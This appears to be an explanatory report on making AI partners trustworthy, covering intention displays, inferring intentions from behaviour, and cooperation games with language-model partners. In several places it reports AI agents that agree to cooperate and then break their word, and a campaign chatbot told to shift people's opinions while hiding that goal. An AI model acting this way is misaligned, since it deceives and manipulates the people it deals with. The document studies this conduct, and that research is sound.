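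The refund bot could give Mr Novak a faithful explanation that he can check: "I refused mainly because you have had three refunds in the past year. If one of them was for a mistake of ours, tell me and I will look again." He could then tell it about the kettle. Once the shop confirmed that the kettle refund was for its own mistake, the bot would count two refunds instead of three, his score would rise to 50, and he would get his money.

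## What are intention-based explanations, and what have experiments shown?

An *intention-based explanation* tells a partner what a system is trying to do, now or next, instead of what caused a past output. Mr Novak's refund bot explained a decision it had already made, but during a booking call the receptionist also needs to know what the caller is about to do. If she says that seven o'clock is taken and the line goes quiet, the caller may be about to suggest another time, consult its customer or hang up. The caller could tell her, "I am checking whether Ms Ortiz can come at nine, which will take about ten seconds."

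### Predicting a partner

Pagliari and colleagues took the idea from research on *joint action*, in which people coordinate their actions in space and time to bring about some change. Joint action works because people are good at guessing what others intend. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, each have to predict when the other will turn or stop. In experiments the paper reviews, people took a partner's task into account when planning their own actions, even when they had no need to.

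Such guesses are harder to make about a machine that has learned its own rules from data, because its operator may not be able to relate its actions to any goal. Pagliari and colleagues argue that this weakens the operator's *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. In their account, the feeling depends on a chain from an intention to an action to its effect, and it is strong when people find it easy to choose an action and the effect is what they predicted. An opaque machine that takes over part of the chain makes the effect harder to predict. In one flight simulator study, people felt less in control the more of the task the autopilot did. Operators who have lost this feeling may stop paying attention, react slowly in an emergency or refuse to use the system.

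The proposed remedy is to show people the machine's intentions before it acts. Some earlier evidence supports this. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* describes two experiments in which people supervised an automated aircraft system. They accepted the system more readily and performed better when it showed its next move in advance, for instance with the word "AVOID" and an arrow.

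However, people can feel more in control than they are. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players moved a dot that responded with a delay. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it obeyed them all. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that inducing such illusions raises ethical questions and that explanation can become manipulation. A deployer might use the same research to make people feel in control of a conversation that its machine is directing.

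The theory is also mainly about operators, such as pilots and drivers, who supervise a machine and may have to take over from it. A receptionist doesn't supervise the booking agent that phones her, but they share the task of finding a time that suits both the restaurant and the customer. She will do this more easily if she can predict what the agent will do with her answers.

### Three levels of intention

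Pagliari and colleagues use the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's model, which divides intentions into three levels. A *distal* intention is the overall goal, which someone may form long before acting and which starts the planning. A *proximal* intention fits the plan to the present situation. A *motor* intention guides the movement from moment to moment. When someone makes tea, her distal intention is to have tea, her proximal intention is to reach for the kettle now that it has boiled, and her motor intention controls the path and grip of her hand.

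Here is how the levels might apply to a booking agent that has identified itself as an AI:

| Level | What the agent is trying to do | What it could say |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | Book Ms Ortiz a table for two on Friday | "I would like to book a table for two on Friday for Ms Ortiz." |
| Proximal | Try another time, because seven is taken | "Half past seven would suit her too, so I will ask about that next." |
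| Motor | Produce the next few sounds | Nothing that would help |

The distal intention of a booking call is almost the same as its purpose, so an agent that discloses its purpose has already stated it. Proximal intentions change with every turn, so no opening line can cover them. Most of them don't need announcing. Saying "I will ask about half past seven next" takes longer than asking, and the receptionist learns nothing extra from it. Announcing the next step is more useful when the agent is about to hand the call to a human operator, or when the receptionist would otherwise hear only silence, such as while the agent consults its customer.

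The motor level doesn't apply well to speech. Someone carrying a sofa benefits from seeing her partner's grip shift, but a listener doesn't need to know the pitch of the next syllable, which would be over before the agent had finished describing it. The nearest equivalent in conversation is probably the small signals speakers use to keep or give up their turn. Duplex's "ums" disguised it as a human, but they also truthfully signalled that it was about to say more.

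### Three experiments in a shared kitchen

Researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, tested the proposal with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The participant controlled one cook and a program controlled the other. The cooks had to carry onions and tomatoes to a pot, start the pot cooking, fetch a dish, fill it with soup and take it to the serving area. Each game lasted 50 seconds, and the pair shared a score based on the recipes they completed. To do well, they had to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

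The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One saw only the kitchen and the orders. The other also saw what the program was going to do, including its recipe and next actions. This display covered all three levels of intention, since a cook's next movement matters in a small kitchen.

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) reported the first experiment in full. Sixty people each played 50 games in five blocks of ten, then rated 23 statements about their partner. Those who could see the program's intentions trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team, but their teams did not score significantly better. These players also pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Perhaps they wasted fewer steps because they could see where their partner was heading.

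Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari describe their second experiment, with 68 people, in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, a short account of the whole series. This time, players could pass items to the program, and the researchers measured the share of players' actions that were passes. Players who saw the program's intentions passed items to it more and again trusted it more, but their teams did significantly worse.

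| Effect of showing the program's intentions | First experiment (60 people) | Second experiment (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program | Higher (*W* = 574.5, *p* = 0.028) | Higher (*F* = 4.085, *p* = 0.047) |
| Behaviour | Fewer key presses (*F* = 4.151, *p* = 0.046) | More actions spent passing items (*F* = 9.482, *p* = 0.003) |
| Team score | No significant difference (*F* = 0.815, *p* = 0.370) | Significantly lower (no statistic given) |

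The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. *W* comes from comparing each person in one group with each person in the other. If each group had 30 people, there were 900 such pairs, and the person who saw the intentions trusted the program more in about 64 percent of them (574.5 ÷ 900), counting ties as half. The expected figure with no effect is 50 percent.

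The evidence on trust is weaker than it appears in the table. With groups of that size, the *p*-value of 0.028 is consistent with a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just short of significance. The effect appeared again in the second experiment, which adds a little support. The result for passing items is much firmer. By a standard conversion, its effect size is about 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for trust in the same experiment, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

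The researchers changed the kitchen for the third experiment, which had 100 participants. In half of the games, both cooks could reach every ingredient. In the other half, only the participant could reach some of them, so the team could not succeed without the participant's help. After each game, participants rated on a five-point scale how responsible they felt for the team's success and how much control they had felt.

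Showing the program's intentions made people feel more responsible in the games where the team depended on them. It also made their feeling of control better match how the game had gone, with more control felt in the more successful games and less in those where the cooperation did not run smoothly. Berberian and colleagues give no test statistics for these results, so it is hard to tell how reliable they are. If they hold up, they are the most encouraging of the series, because people who could see the program's plans judged their own control more accurately instead of just feeling better about it.

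### Trust in a poor cook

The program was not good at the cooking task. Teams in the first experiment tended to score lower when it contributed more, and Le Guillou and colleagues took this to mean that people did better by acting for themselves than by trying to coordinate with it. Handing over an onion takes a player a moment and benefits her only if her partner uses it well. In the second experiment, people who saw the program's intentions handed over more and lost points.

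Their extra trust was therefore partly misplaced. The display showed them what the program would do next, but not how well it would do it. Knowing a program's next step can make it easier to work around, but doesn't justify giving it more of the work. Some of the added trust may have been trust that the program would do what it had just displayed, which is reasonable. But Le Guillou and colleagues describe what they measured as trust in the program's efficient action, and its performance did not justify an increase in that trust.

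Berberian and colleagues attribute the lack of better scores to the poor algorithm, and find it remarkable that people cooperated with it anyway. They conclude that communication matters more than performance in winning trust. Sellers could misuse this finding to win trust in a poor product.

Le Guillou's doctoral thesis, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), reports that after the researchers improved the program, displaying its intentions had less effect on both behaviour and feelings. One explanation is that people could see for themselves that the program was competent, so they learned little more from its stated intentions. But the result also means that the display raised trust most when the program deserved it least, which is the opposite of what calibrating trust requires.

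The thesis also reports that people who saw only the proximal or only the motor intentions behaved more cooperatively, though they did not report more trust, and their teams did not lose points as teams had with the full display. Knowing a partner's next step may be enough to coordinate with it, while seeing the whole plan seems to make the partner look more competent than it is.

Pagliari and colleagues had suggested also showing how likely the system was to achieve its goal, which the display did not do. They cite an experiment in which a system that assisted with piloting showed how confident it was in each choice. People felt more in control, trusted its decisions more and performed better. A cook that displayed "onion soup, which I finish in time in about four games out of ten" would have given players a reason to keep the onions. The figure would have to be accurate, and a deployer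 with a poor product has little incentive to publish it.

Both groups in the kitchen game knew that their partner was artificial, and the groups differed only in whether it showed its intentions. The experiments therefore don't establish whether showing intentions makes up for what a machine loses by disclosing that it is one. Testing that would also require groups who believed that their partner was human. The players also didn't converse with their partner. They saw its intentions on a screen as they played, whereas an artificial caller has to interrupt the business of the call to state them.

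The partners also shared one score, so a player could not gain by letting the program down, as a player can in the prisoner's dilemma. Passing an onion therefore shows a willingness to coordinate, but not to cooperate at one's own expense. If people exploit machines partly because they feel little guilt about it, seeing a machine's plans more clearly could even make the machine easier to exploit.

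### Does knowing the plan put people in control?

Several researchers have used simulated driving to study how intention-based explanations affect people's sense of agency. *Aligning Minds and Machines* compared explanations of a car's proximal intentions, its distal intentions, both or neither. People felt less in control when the AI helped to drive, and explanations restored some of their sense of control, especially when they covered both kinds of intention. The benefit shrank when people had said what they wanted and the car produced a different outcome, which makes sense because explaining a right turn does little to reassure someone who wanted to turn left.

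*Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023) also found that people had the strongest sense of agency when a car explained both its proximal and its distal intentions. The study used an implicit measure, which does not ask people how they feel. A common one relies on people perceiving a voluntary act and its result as closer together in time than they really are. The more the interval seems to shrink, the stronger the sense of agency is supposed to be.

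Implicit and explicit measures of the sense of agency don't always agree. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that the same partner strengthened people's sense of agency by the implicit measure and weakened it by the explicit one. A claim that explanations restore the sense of agency therefore needs to specify the measure. For a deployer who wants to know whether people will tolerate a machine, the explicit measure is probably the better guide, because it records what people say they feel.

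There is also evidence that talk of intentions could backfire. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) studied people who shared a task with a robot. People feel less in control of events when someone else who could act is present, and seeing a robot as an intentional agent had a similar effect. An explanation phrased as an intention encourages people to see the machine that way. Pagliari and colleagues hope that sharing intentions will make the machine a partner in control, but it might instead make people feel that the machine is in charge.

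More detail doesn't necessarily help either. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with advice from an AI. Those who received detailed reasons rated their autonomy slightly lower than those who received brief ones (3.73 against 3.84). The AI was explaining its recommendations, not stating what it would do next. Still, a receptionist who has to listen to a booking agent explain itself at length may well feel less in control of the call.

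### Calculating an intention from behaviour

The cooking program followed a plan that its designers could display. A modern system has often learned its behaviour, and nobody has written down its goals. An observer could ask a language model for its intentions, but the answer may not be faithful. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, instead infer intentions from a record of what the system has done.

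An observer first describes each moment as one of a limited number of *states*. From the record, she counts how often the system takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each new state. She then proposes a *desire d*, which consists of a set of desirable states and an action *a* that the system would take in them. The system's intention to fulfil the desire from a state *s* is the probability that it will reach one of those states and take that action there:

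*I*(*s*) = Σ *P*(path) × *P*(*a* | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from *s* to a desirable state. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step depends on both the system's choice and the world's response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant has just told the booking agent that seven o'clock is taken. The desirable states are those in which the restaurant has offered another time that suits Ms Ortiz, and the desirable action is to accept it. In past calls, the agent went on in one of two ways:

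- In 80 percent of calls it asked for half past seven. The restaurant could offer that 60 percent of the time, and the agent then accepted in 90 percent of cases. This path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432.
- In the other 20 percent it asked which times were free. The restaurant named a suitable one half of the time, and the agent again accepted in 90 percent of cases. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09.

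The agent's intention to book another time is 0.432 + 0.09 = 0.522. The observer says that the agent has this intention only if that probability is at least the *commitment threshold*, which she chooses. She would attribute the intention at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. A lower threshold lets her explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of her explanations will be wrong. The method makes her choice of threshold explicit and lets her measure both effects.

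Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested their method on *Overcooked*, using 1,500 recorded games for each model of an agent's behaviour. In one state, an agent stood in front of a finished soup with a dish in its hands, and its intention to serve was only 0.505, although it looked certain to serve the soup. In the recorded games, it often left the job to its partner when the partner was near the dishes. Taking the soup raised the figure by 0.08, so the method could generate the answer "Because that made serving more likely" to the question "Why did it pick up the soup?" The researchers did not test whether people find such answers helpful.

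*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) points out that the definition mixes how hard an agent is trying with how easy the task is. Suppose the booking agent behaves the same way towards a busier restaurant, which can offer a suitable time in only 20 percent of cases, whichever question the agent asks. The agent's intention drops to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, although any desire it has for the table is unchanged.

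To address this, Montese also calculates the *potential intention*, which is the highest probability the agent could reach if it always chose the best action.

| | First restaurant | Busier restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, from the agent's usual behaviour | 0.522 | 0.18 |
| Potential intention, from the best possible behaviour | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The agent comes close to its best possible result in both restaurants, so it is evidently trying to get a table in both. In the first restaurant, an agent that hung up as soon as it heard that seven was taken would have an intention of 0 and a potential intention of 0.6, and nobody would say that it was trying.

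This method would be difficult to use on a real telephone call, because callers and receptionists can say almost anything, whereas a kitchen in a video game has few enough states to count. The method also can't account for actions missing from the record, and it finds only desires that somebody has proposed. If an agent were trying to learn how full the restaurant was on behalf of a rival, the observer would have to suspect this before she could test for it. Montese also doubts that the method will reliably explain agents that contain language models, which now include Google's booking service.

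### Can a machine intend anything?

A critic may object that a booking agent only processes text and has no goals of its own. If so, an intention-based explanation misleads people in a new way, just after the agent has told them that it is a machine.

Pagliari and colleagues treat the question as open. They define an intention as an initial representation of a goal, formed before the behaviour begins, and think that some internal states of artificial systems share some properties of low-level intentions. Otherwise, they rely on what Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a receptionist might predict the booking agent's behaviour by thinking, "It wants a table on Friday and knows that seven is taken, so it will ask for another time." This is a good prediction, and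 she can make it in a second, but she could not make it by studying the software, even if she had access to it.

People readily adopt this stance towards machines. Bramley, Lucas, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge explanations of what cars did in traffic. The more people thought an explanation referred to a purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and it made no difference whether they believed a person or a computer was driving. If a booking agent refused to speak of its aims, people would still attribute aims to it, but they would have to guess what they were. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that stops work and leaves. An observer may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it has gone to recharge.

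The intentional stance answers only part of the objection. It justifies using the word "intend" to predict behavior, but people also take the word to imply a commitment. If someone tells a colleague "I'm going to finish this by six," he has a reason to rely on her and can hold it against her if she goes home at five. A machine can't feel bound by what it has said. The probabilistic definition also stretches the word. If an agent keeps receptionists on the line for over four minutes in nine calls out of ten, an observer who listed this among the agent's desires would find a strong intention to do it, though most people would call it a side effect.

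Deployers could meet much of the objection by choosing the agent's words carefully and checking them against what it does. "I am going to ask Ms Ortiz about nine o'clock" is a claim about the next few seconds, while "I really want to find something that works for both of us" suggests a concern for the restaurant that the agent may not have. The first kind of statement is also easy to test, because a deployer can use its recorded calls to count how often the agent did what it had just announced. If the agent says that it will ring back by six and does so in 60 percent of cases, the receptionist should not hold the table, whether or not the agent has real intentions.

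## Can conversation and experience restore cooperation with a known machine?

People usually cooperate more with each other if they can talk first. A receptionist can question a booking agent that promises to ring back by six, but players in the cooking game and the 2019 experiment could not question their partners. In the 2019 experiment, a sentence of encouragement from the researchers did not increase cooperation with the bot. Several recent experiments test whether talking first increases cooperation when people know that their partner is a machine, and whether they treat it differently once they have some experience of it.

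### A few minutes of chat

*Playing Against the Machine* describes an experiment at two British universities between March and June 2026, in which 234 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Most played with GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI, and were told so in the instructions. The rest played with each other. Everyone played seven games, with a new partner each time. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so the expected length of a game was five rounds. If both players cooperated in a round, they earned 30 points each, and if both defected, they earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned nothing.

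The researchers varied when players could chat. One group could not chat, one could write freely for three minutes before each game, and one could write for two minutes before every round. The pairs of people had 40 seconds before every round.

| Partner and conversation | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
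| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. With the same opportunities to talk, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so the safest reading is that people who could talk with their partner cooperated no less with the AI than with a person.

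The experiment has no group of people who played each other in silence, so it can't show there was a machine penalty that conversation could remove. In an earlier study with the same payoffs, silent pairs of people cooperated in only 26 percent of rounds, but one move in ten came out wrong in that game, which made cooperating riskier. In addition, the two groups that chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, while the other two played at Birmingham. Differences between the students could explain a gap of 8 points, though hardly one of 35.

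### Why one chat was enough

Cooperating in this game is a better bet than it looks. Suppose your partner will either cooperate until you defect or defect throughout, and you are choosing between the same two strategies. With a partner of the cooperative kind, you can expect 150 points over a game if you cooperate (5 × 30) and 105 if you defect (37 + 4 × 17). With a partner who always defects, you can expect 68 if you start by cooperating (0 + 4 × 17) and 85 if you don't (5 × 17). Let *q* be the probability that your partner is cooperative. Cooperating is at least as good when

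150*q* + 68(1 − *q*) ≥ 105*q* + 85(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is at least 17/62, or about 27 percent. A conversation doesn't have to convince you that your partner is honest. It only has to persuade you that there is slightly more than one chance in four.

In the chats before a game, 98 percent of GPT-5.2's contributions set out a rule for how it would play, most often that it would copy the other player's last move. It then cooperated on its first move in about nine games out of ten or more. It was just as cooperative when it could not talk, but people cooperated on only 58 percent of their opening moves in the silent games, compared with more than 90 percent after a chat. The machine's cooperation was much more persuasive when it also explained how it would play.

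When both sides could chat before every round, people used different strategies with human and AI partners. The researchers estimated which simple rule best fitted each player's choices. The most common rule with a human partner was *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. It fitted 40 percent of players with a human partner and none with the AI. The most common rule with the AI was to always cooperate, which fitted 40 percent of players, compared with 15 percent with a human partner. This second difference was not quite significant.

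These rules lead to different moves only after somebody has defected, and only 16 percent of the rounds with the AI came after a defection. Some of the apparently unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate. If they were unconditional, the high cooperation rate is less reassuring, because a deployer could win people over with a friendly machine and then have it exploit them.

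### A machine that never defects

Players in that experiment had a selfish reason to cooperate, since a betrayed partner could punish them in the next round. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed that reason by having 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. The two players exchanged four messages before each round. The machines all ran on GPT-4, with one of three personas. A *cooperative* agent tried to help its partner, a *selfish* agent looked after itself, and a *fair* agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

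Half of the students knew whether they were playing with people or machines. These students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people, but significantly less often with selfish or cooperative agents. Cooperating less was a reasonable response to the selfish agents, but the cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their agreements. The students often agreed to cooperate with these cooperative agents and then defected.

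The earlier calculation about guilt would predict this result if people feel little guilt towards a machine. The result also shows that conversation can achieve only a limited amount, because the cooperative agents' messages were, if anything, clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'.

The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, usually to avoid a risk or an unequal result, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when machines occasionally broke promises. They think people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but won't be exploited. However, the personas differed in their messages as well as their moves, so the experiment can't establish that the broken promises themselves increased cooperation. A deployer who made its machine break promises on purpose would also be deceiving people again, in a different way.

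### Learning which kind of partner is reliable

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose their partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied that choice in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a *selector* had 10 points and met two *candidates*. She could ask them both one question and read their answers. She then kept the points or gave them to one candidate. If she gave them away, the researchers tripled them to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. In mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

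The bots were much better partners. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. They were also easy to recognise, because their replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' averaged 48. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 percent of the rounds where one was available.

| What selectors could see | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
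|---|---|---|
| No labels, all rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Labels, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Labels, second half of the game | 54% | 39% |

Selectors never developed a preference for the generous bots when candidates were unlabeled. In the second experiment, when candidates were labeled, selectors avoided bots at first but came to prefer them. They were reluctant early on even though they expected bots to return at least as much as people. One possible reason is that the chosen candidate also receives 30 points, and selectors may prefer to give those to someone who can spend them.

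The label helped because selectors could keep separate accounts. Jiang and colleagues modelled their learning with a standard rule in which a person moves her estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate),

where *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose that *α* is 0.3 and a selector expects 13 points from everyone. She then meets a bot that returns 19 and a person who returns 11. If she can see the labels, she raises her estimate for bots to 14.8 and lowers her estimate for people to 12.4. If she can't, she has a single estimate, which rises to 14.8 and then falls to about 13.7, and she expects that much from the next candidate of either kind. The real selectors in the unlabelled groups made roughly this mistake. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, so they gave people credit for the bots' generosity and blamed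 bots for people's meanness.

In the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds instead of ten, bots overtook people even without labels. But selectors who saw no labels still made less accurate estimates, and more of them stopped investing and kept their points. Labels seem to have made learning faster and more precise without being strictly necessary.

Two features of the game made learning easier than it would be for a restaurant. First, at the end of each round, selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they had turned down. Someone who avoided bots still found out how generous they were, whereas a receptionist who hangs up on a machine never learns whether its customer would have come. Second, the bots behaved more alike than people did. Within a round, their returns had a variance of about 11, compared with 42 for people. If half of the bots had been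 greedy, selectors could not have used the label "bot" to tell them from the generous ones, just as they could not tell bots from people when the labels were hidden. If the machines that call businesses differed that much, a business would need to know whose machine was calling, as well as that the caller was a machine.

### One machine among three people

The label may matter less when people can't see what each partner does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, researchers put 236 participants into groups of three people and one program, which they described either as a person or as an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to its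 contributor.

Contributions started at between 40 and 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. The AI label reduced contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. They had not registered that limit in advance, but the result is still stronger than merely failing to find a difference.

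The program's behavior also made no significant difference to what people gave, although it contributed everything in some groups and nothing in others. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not reward or punish the program for its contribution. The finding suggests that an AI label does little harm in a large shared project where nobody tracks individual contributions. A telephone call is at the other extreme, since the receptionist has one partner and knows who said what.

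The result may also depend on having people in the majority. In a repeated contribution game with nearly 2,000 participants, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues did find that people cooperated less with partners they took to be machines (*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*). According to *Bounded Normative Equivalence*, those participants believed that all their partners were machines. Cooperation rose when players could either reward or punish each other, but the difference disappeared only when they could do both.

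### Explaining whose interests a move serves

A partner that talks well may still be working against you, and an explanation of who gains from its moves could help you notice. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2025) develops such explanations for games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One kind estimates what a move is worth to every player. Another shows what the other players will probably do next. A third measures how far two players' interests coincide by simulating many continuations of the game and calculating the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

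The third kind might work like this for a booking, with invented numbers. If the customer gets a table and turns up, she and the restaurant both gain 2. If she books several tables and drops this one, she gains 3 and the restaurant loses 1. If she gets no table, both get 0. Suppose that in ten simulated calls she turns up seven times, drops the table once and gets no table twice. The correlation between her gains and the restaurant's is then 0.29. If she instead turns up four times, drops the table four times and gets no table twice, it is −0.27, and the restaurant would be wise to ask for a deposit.

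Orner and colleagues tested their explanations on 23 experienced players of *Diplomacy*, a board game of shifting alliances, and on 33 computer science students. The students read private conversations among three AI agents suspected of a robbery, each of which would later declare the other two innocent or guilty. The students then judged which of two messages one agent should send. After seeing the explanation, they moved towards the message it supported in 73 percent of cases and away from it in 5 percent. In 59 percent of cases they also moved towards its assessment of which agent was friendlier.

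People evidently found these explanations persuasive, but the researchers judged the messages with the same simulations that produced the explanations. People would have followed the explanations just as readily if the simulations had been wrong about how the agents behave. The participants also used the explanations as advice and had no stake in the game themselves, so their answers don't show whether people would cooperate more with a machine that explained itself this way. A deployer could also make its interests look closer to the listener's by assuming that its customers always turn up.

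### Why the 2019 result was different

In 2019 the bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, and the gap did not close over 50 rounds. The most obvious difference from the British experiment of 2026 is that the earlier bot could not talk. Researchers have tested language directly and found that it raises cooperation with a known AI. *Playing Against the Machine* cites Crandall and colleagues, who found that ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and S++, the algorithm from 2019. But to show that talk removes a penalty for machines, an experiment needs silent and talking partners of both kinds, human and machine, and the British one had only three of those four groups.

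The partner's strategy also matters, as Wang and colleagues showed by giving equally fluent machines different personas. S++ became less likely to seek cooperation after disappointing rounds, while GPT-5.2 mostly copied its partner, a rule people could easily understand. Nobody has compared these two programs in the same game with the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the 2019 and 2026 results comes from their strategies.

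Incentives explain some of the results but probably not the main contrast. Players in the 2019 experiment stayed with one partner for at least 50 rounds, so they had more to gain from lasting cooperation than players whose games averaged about five. In the selection experiments, the selfish choice was to trust the better partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a selfish player can score more by defecting against a machine that reliably cooperates. Someone might therefore prefer a bot as a business partner and still cheat it when she could. Makovi and colleagues deliberately varied incentives, and their result supports the idea that people treat machines better when good and bad behaviour both have consequences.

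The hardest explanation to test is that people have become used to AI, because experimenters cannot randomly assign participants to 2017 or 2026. Indirect evidence gives it little support. Dvorak and colleagues found that people cooperated less when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision, so the penalty persisted after ChatGPT's release. Conversation could also win cooperation for a machine before most people had talked with one. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports an experiment that first appeared online in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. When a partner proposed to cooperate and kept its word, about 60 to 80 percent of people did the same, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

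### Are a machine's promises cheap talk?

Economists call a message such as "I will cooperate" *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly change the sender's payoff or bind her to do what she says. In the British experiment, a player who planned to defect would earn 37 points if her partner cooperated and 17 if he didn't, so she also had a reason to promise cooperation. If honest and dishonest players make the same promise, their partners can't use it to tell them apart.

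A non-binding promise can still be worth believing if the speaker will want to keep it. In a repeated game like the British one, a player whose partner believes her can expect 150 points if she keeps her word and 105 if she breaks it. When two people meet only once, breaking a believed promise always earns more. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents took advantage of this by reaching agreements about as often as pairs of people did and then frequently breaking them. Their messages were generally about as good as human ones, so a listener could not have told from the writing which machine would keep its word.

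In the British games with a chat before every round, GPT-5.2 announced a copying rule 436 times and followed it in the next move 89 percent of the time. Threats were less reliable. Players who had threatened punishment carried it out in only half of the 108 cases where their partner had just defected. *Playing Against the Machine* attributes this to the human participants, but the figure combines both sides, and people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in those games, so the AI made most of the threats that were not carried out.

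Selectors in the partner-selection experiments learned from such records. Once they could see the labels, they came to expect that bots would return what they promised and that people would return less. Their trust was well calibrated, but it was based on one model that had no instructions to make a profit. If other companies' machines have a good reputation, a deployer could use the label "AI" to make people believe promises that its own machine will break.

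A further weakness of a booking agent's promise is that the customer has to keep it. When an agent says that Ms Ortiz will be there at seven, only she can make that true, whereas the machines in these experiments made promises about their own next move, which the software could keep. Gemini can't pay a deposit to back up the promise, so a restaurant that wants to know how reliable it is should check how often customers have turned up for that service's bookings.

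## What happens when a chatbot says what it is trying to achieve?

A restaurant can check a booking agent's promises by counting the customers who turn up. People have no such record when a chatbot tries to persuade them, and they may not realise what it is doing unless it discloses its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such disclosure on a political campaign's chatbot. Disclosing its purpose and instructions halved its influence, while a notice saying only that it was an AI made practically no difference.

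### A campaign chatbot with its instructions on show

The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to identify AI systems took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on three sliders from 0 to 100, chatted with an OpenAI model for two to six rounds, and then rated the policy again. In the survey, the researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

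The researchers had instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts, studies and expert opinions, and not to reveal this goal. The instructions were the same for every participant. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to the notice.

One group saw no notice. A second saw a card saying that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message. The third group's card added that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and said that it had been told not to reveal this. The card also included the chatbot's main instructions word for word.

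| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the researchers estimated that adding the purpose and instructions led to a reduction of 6.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. A fifth of the third group could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Among those who could, the estimated reduction was larger, at about 8.6 points.

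### Why the label changed nothing

An ordinary significance test can't show that a label has no effect, because a small or noisy experiment may miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as too small to matter. They then tested whether they could rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more and, separately, an increase of that size.

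The label made no meaningful difference to the chatbot's influence. The adjusted difference between the label and no notice was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23, which put it about three standard errors from either limit for a meaningful difference. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08. At the low end of that range, the label would have removed about 2 of the chatbot's 12.6 points of influence. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or how manipulative people found the chatbot.

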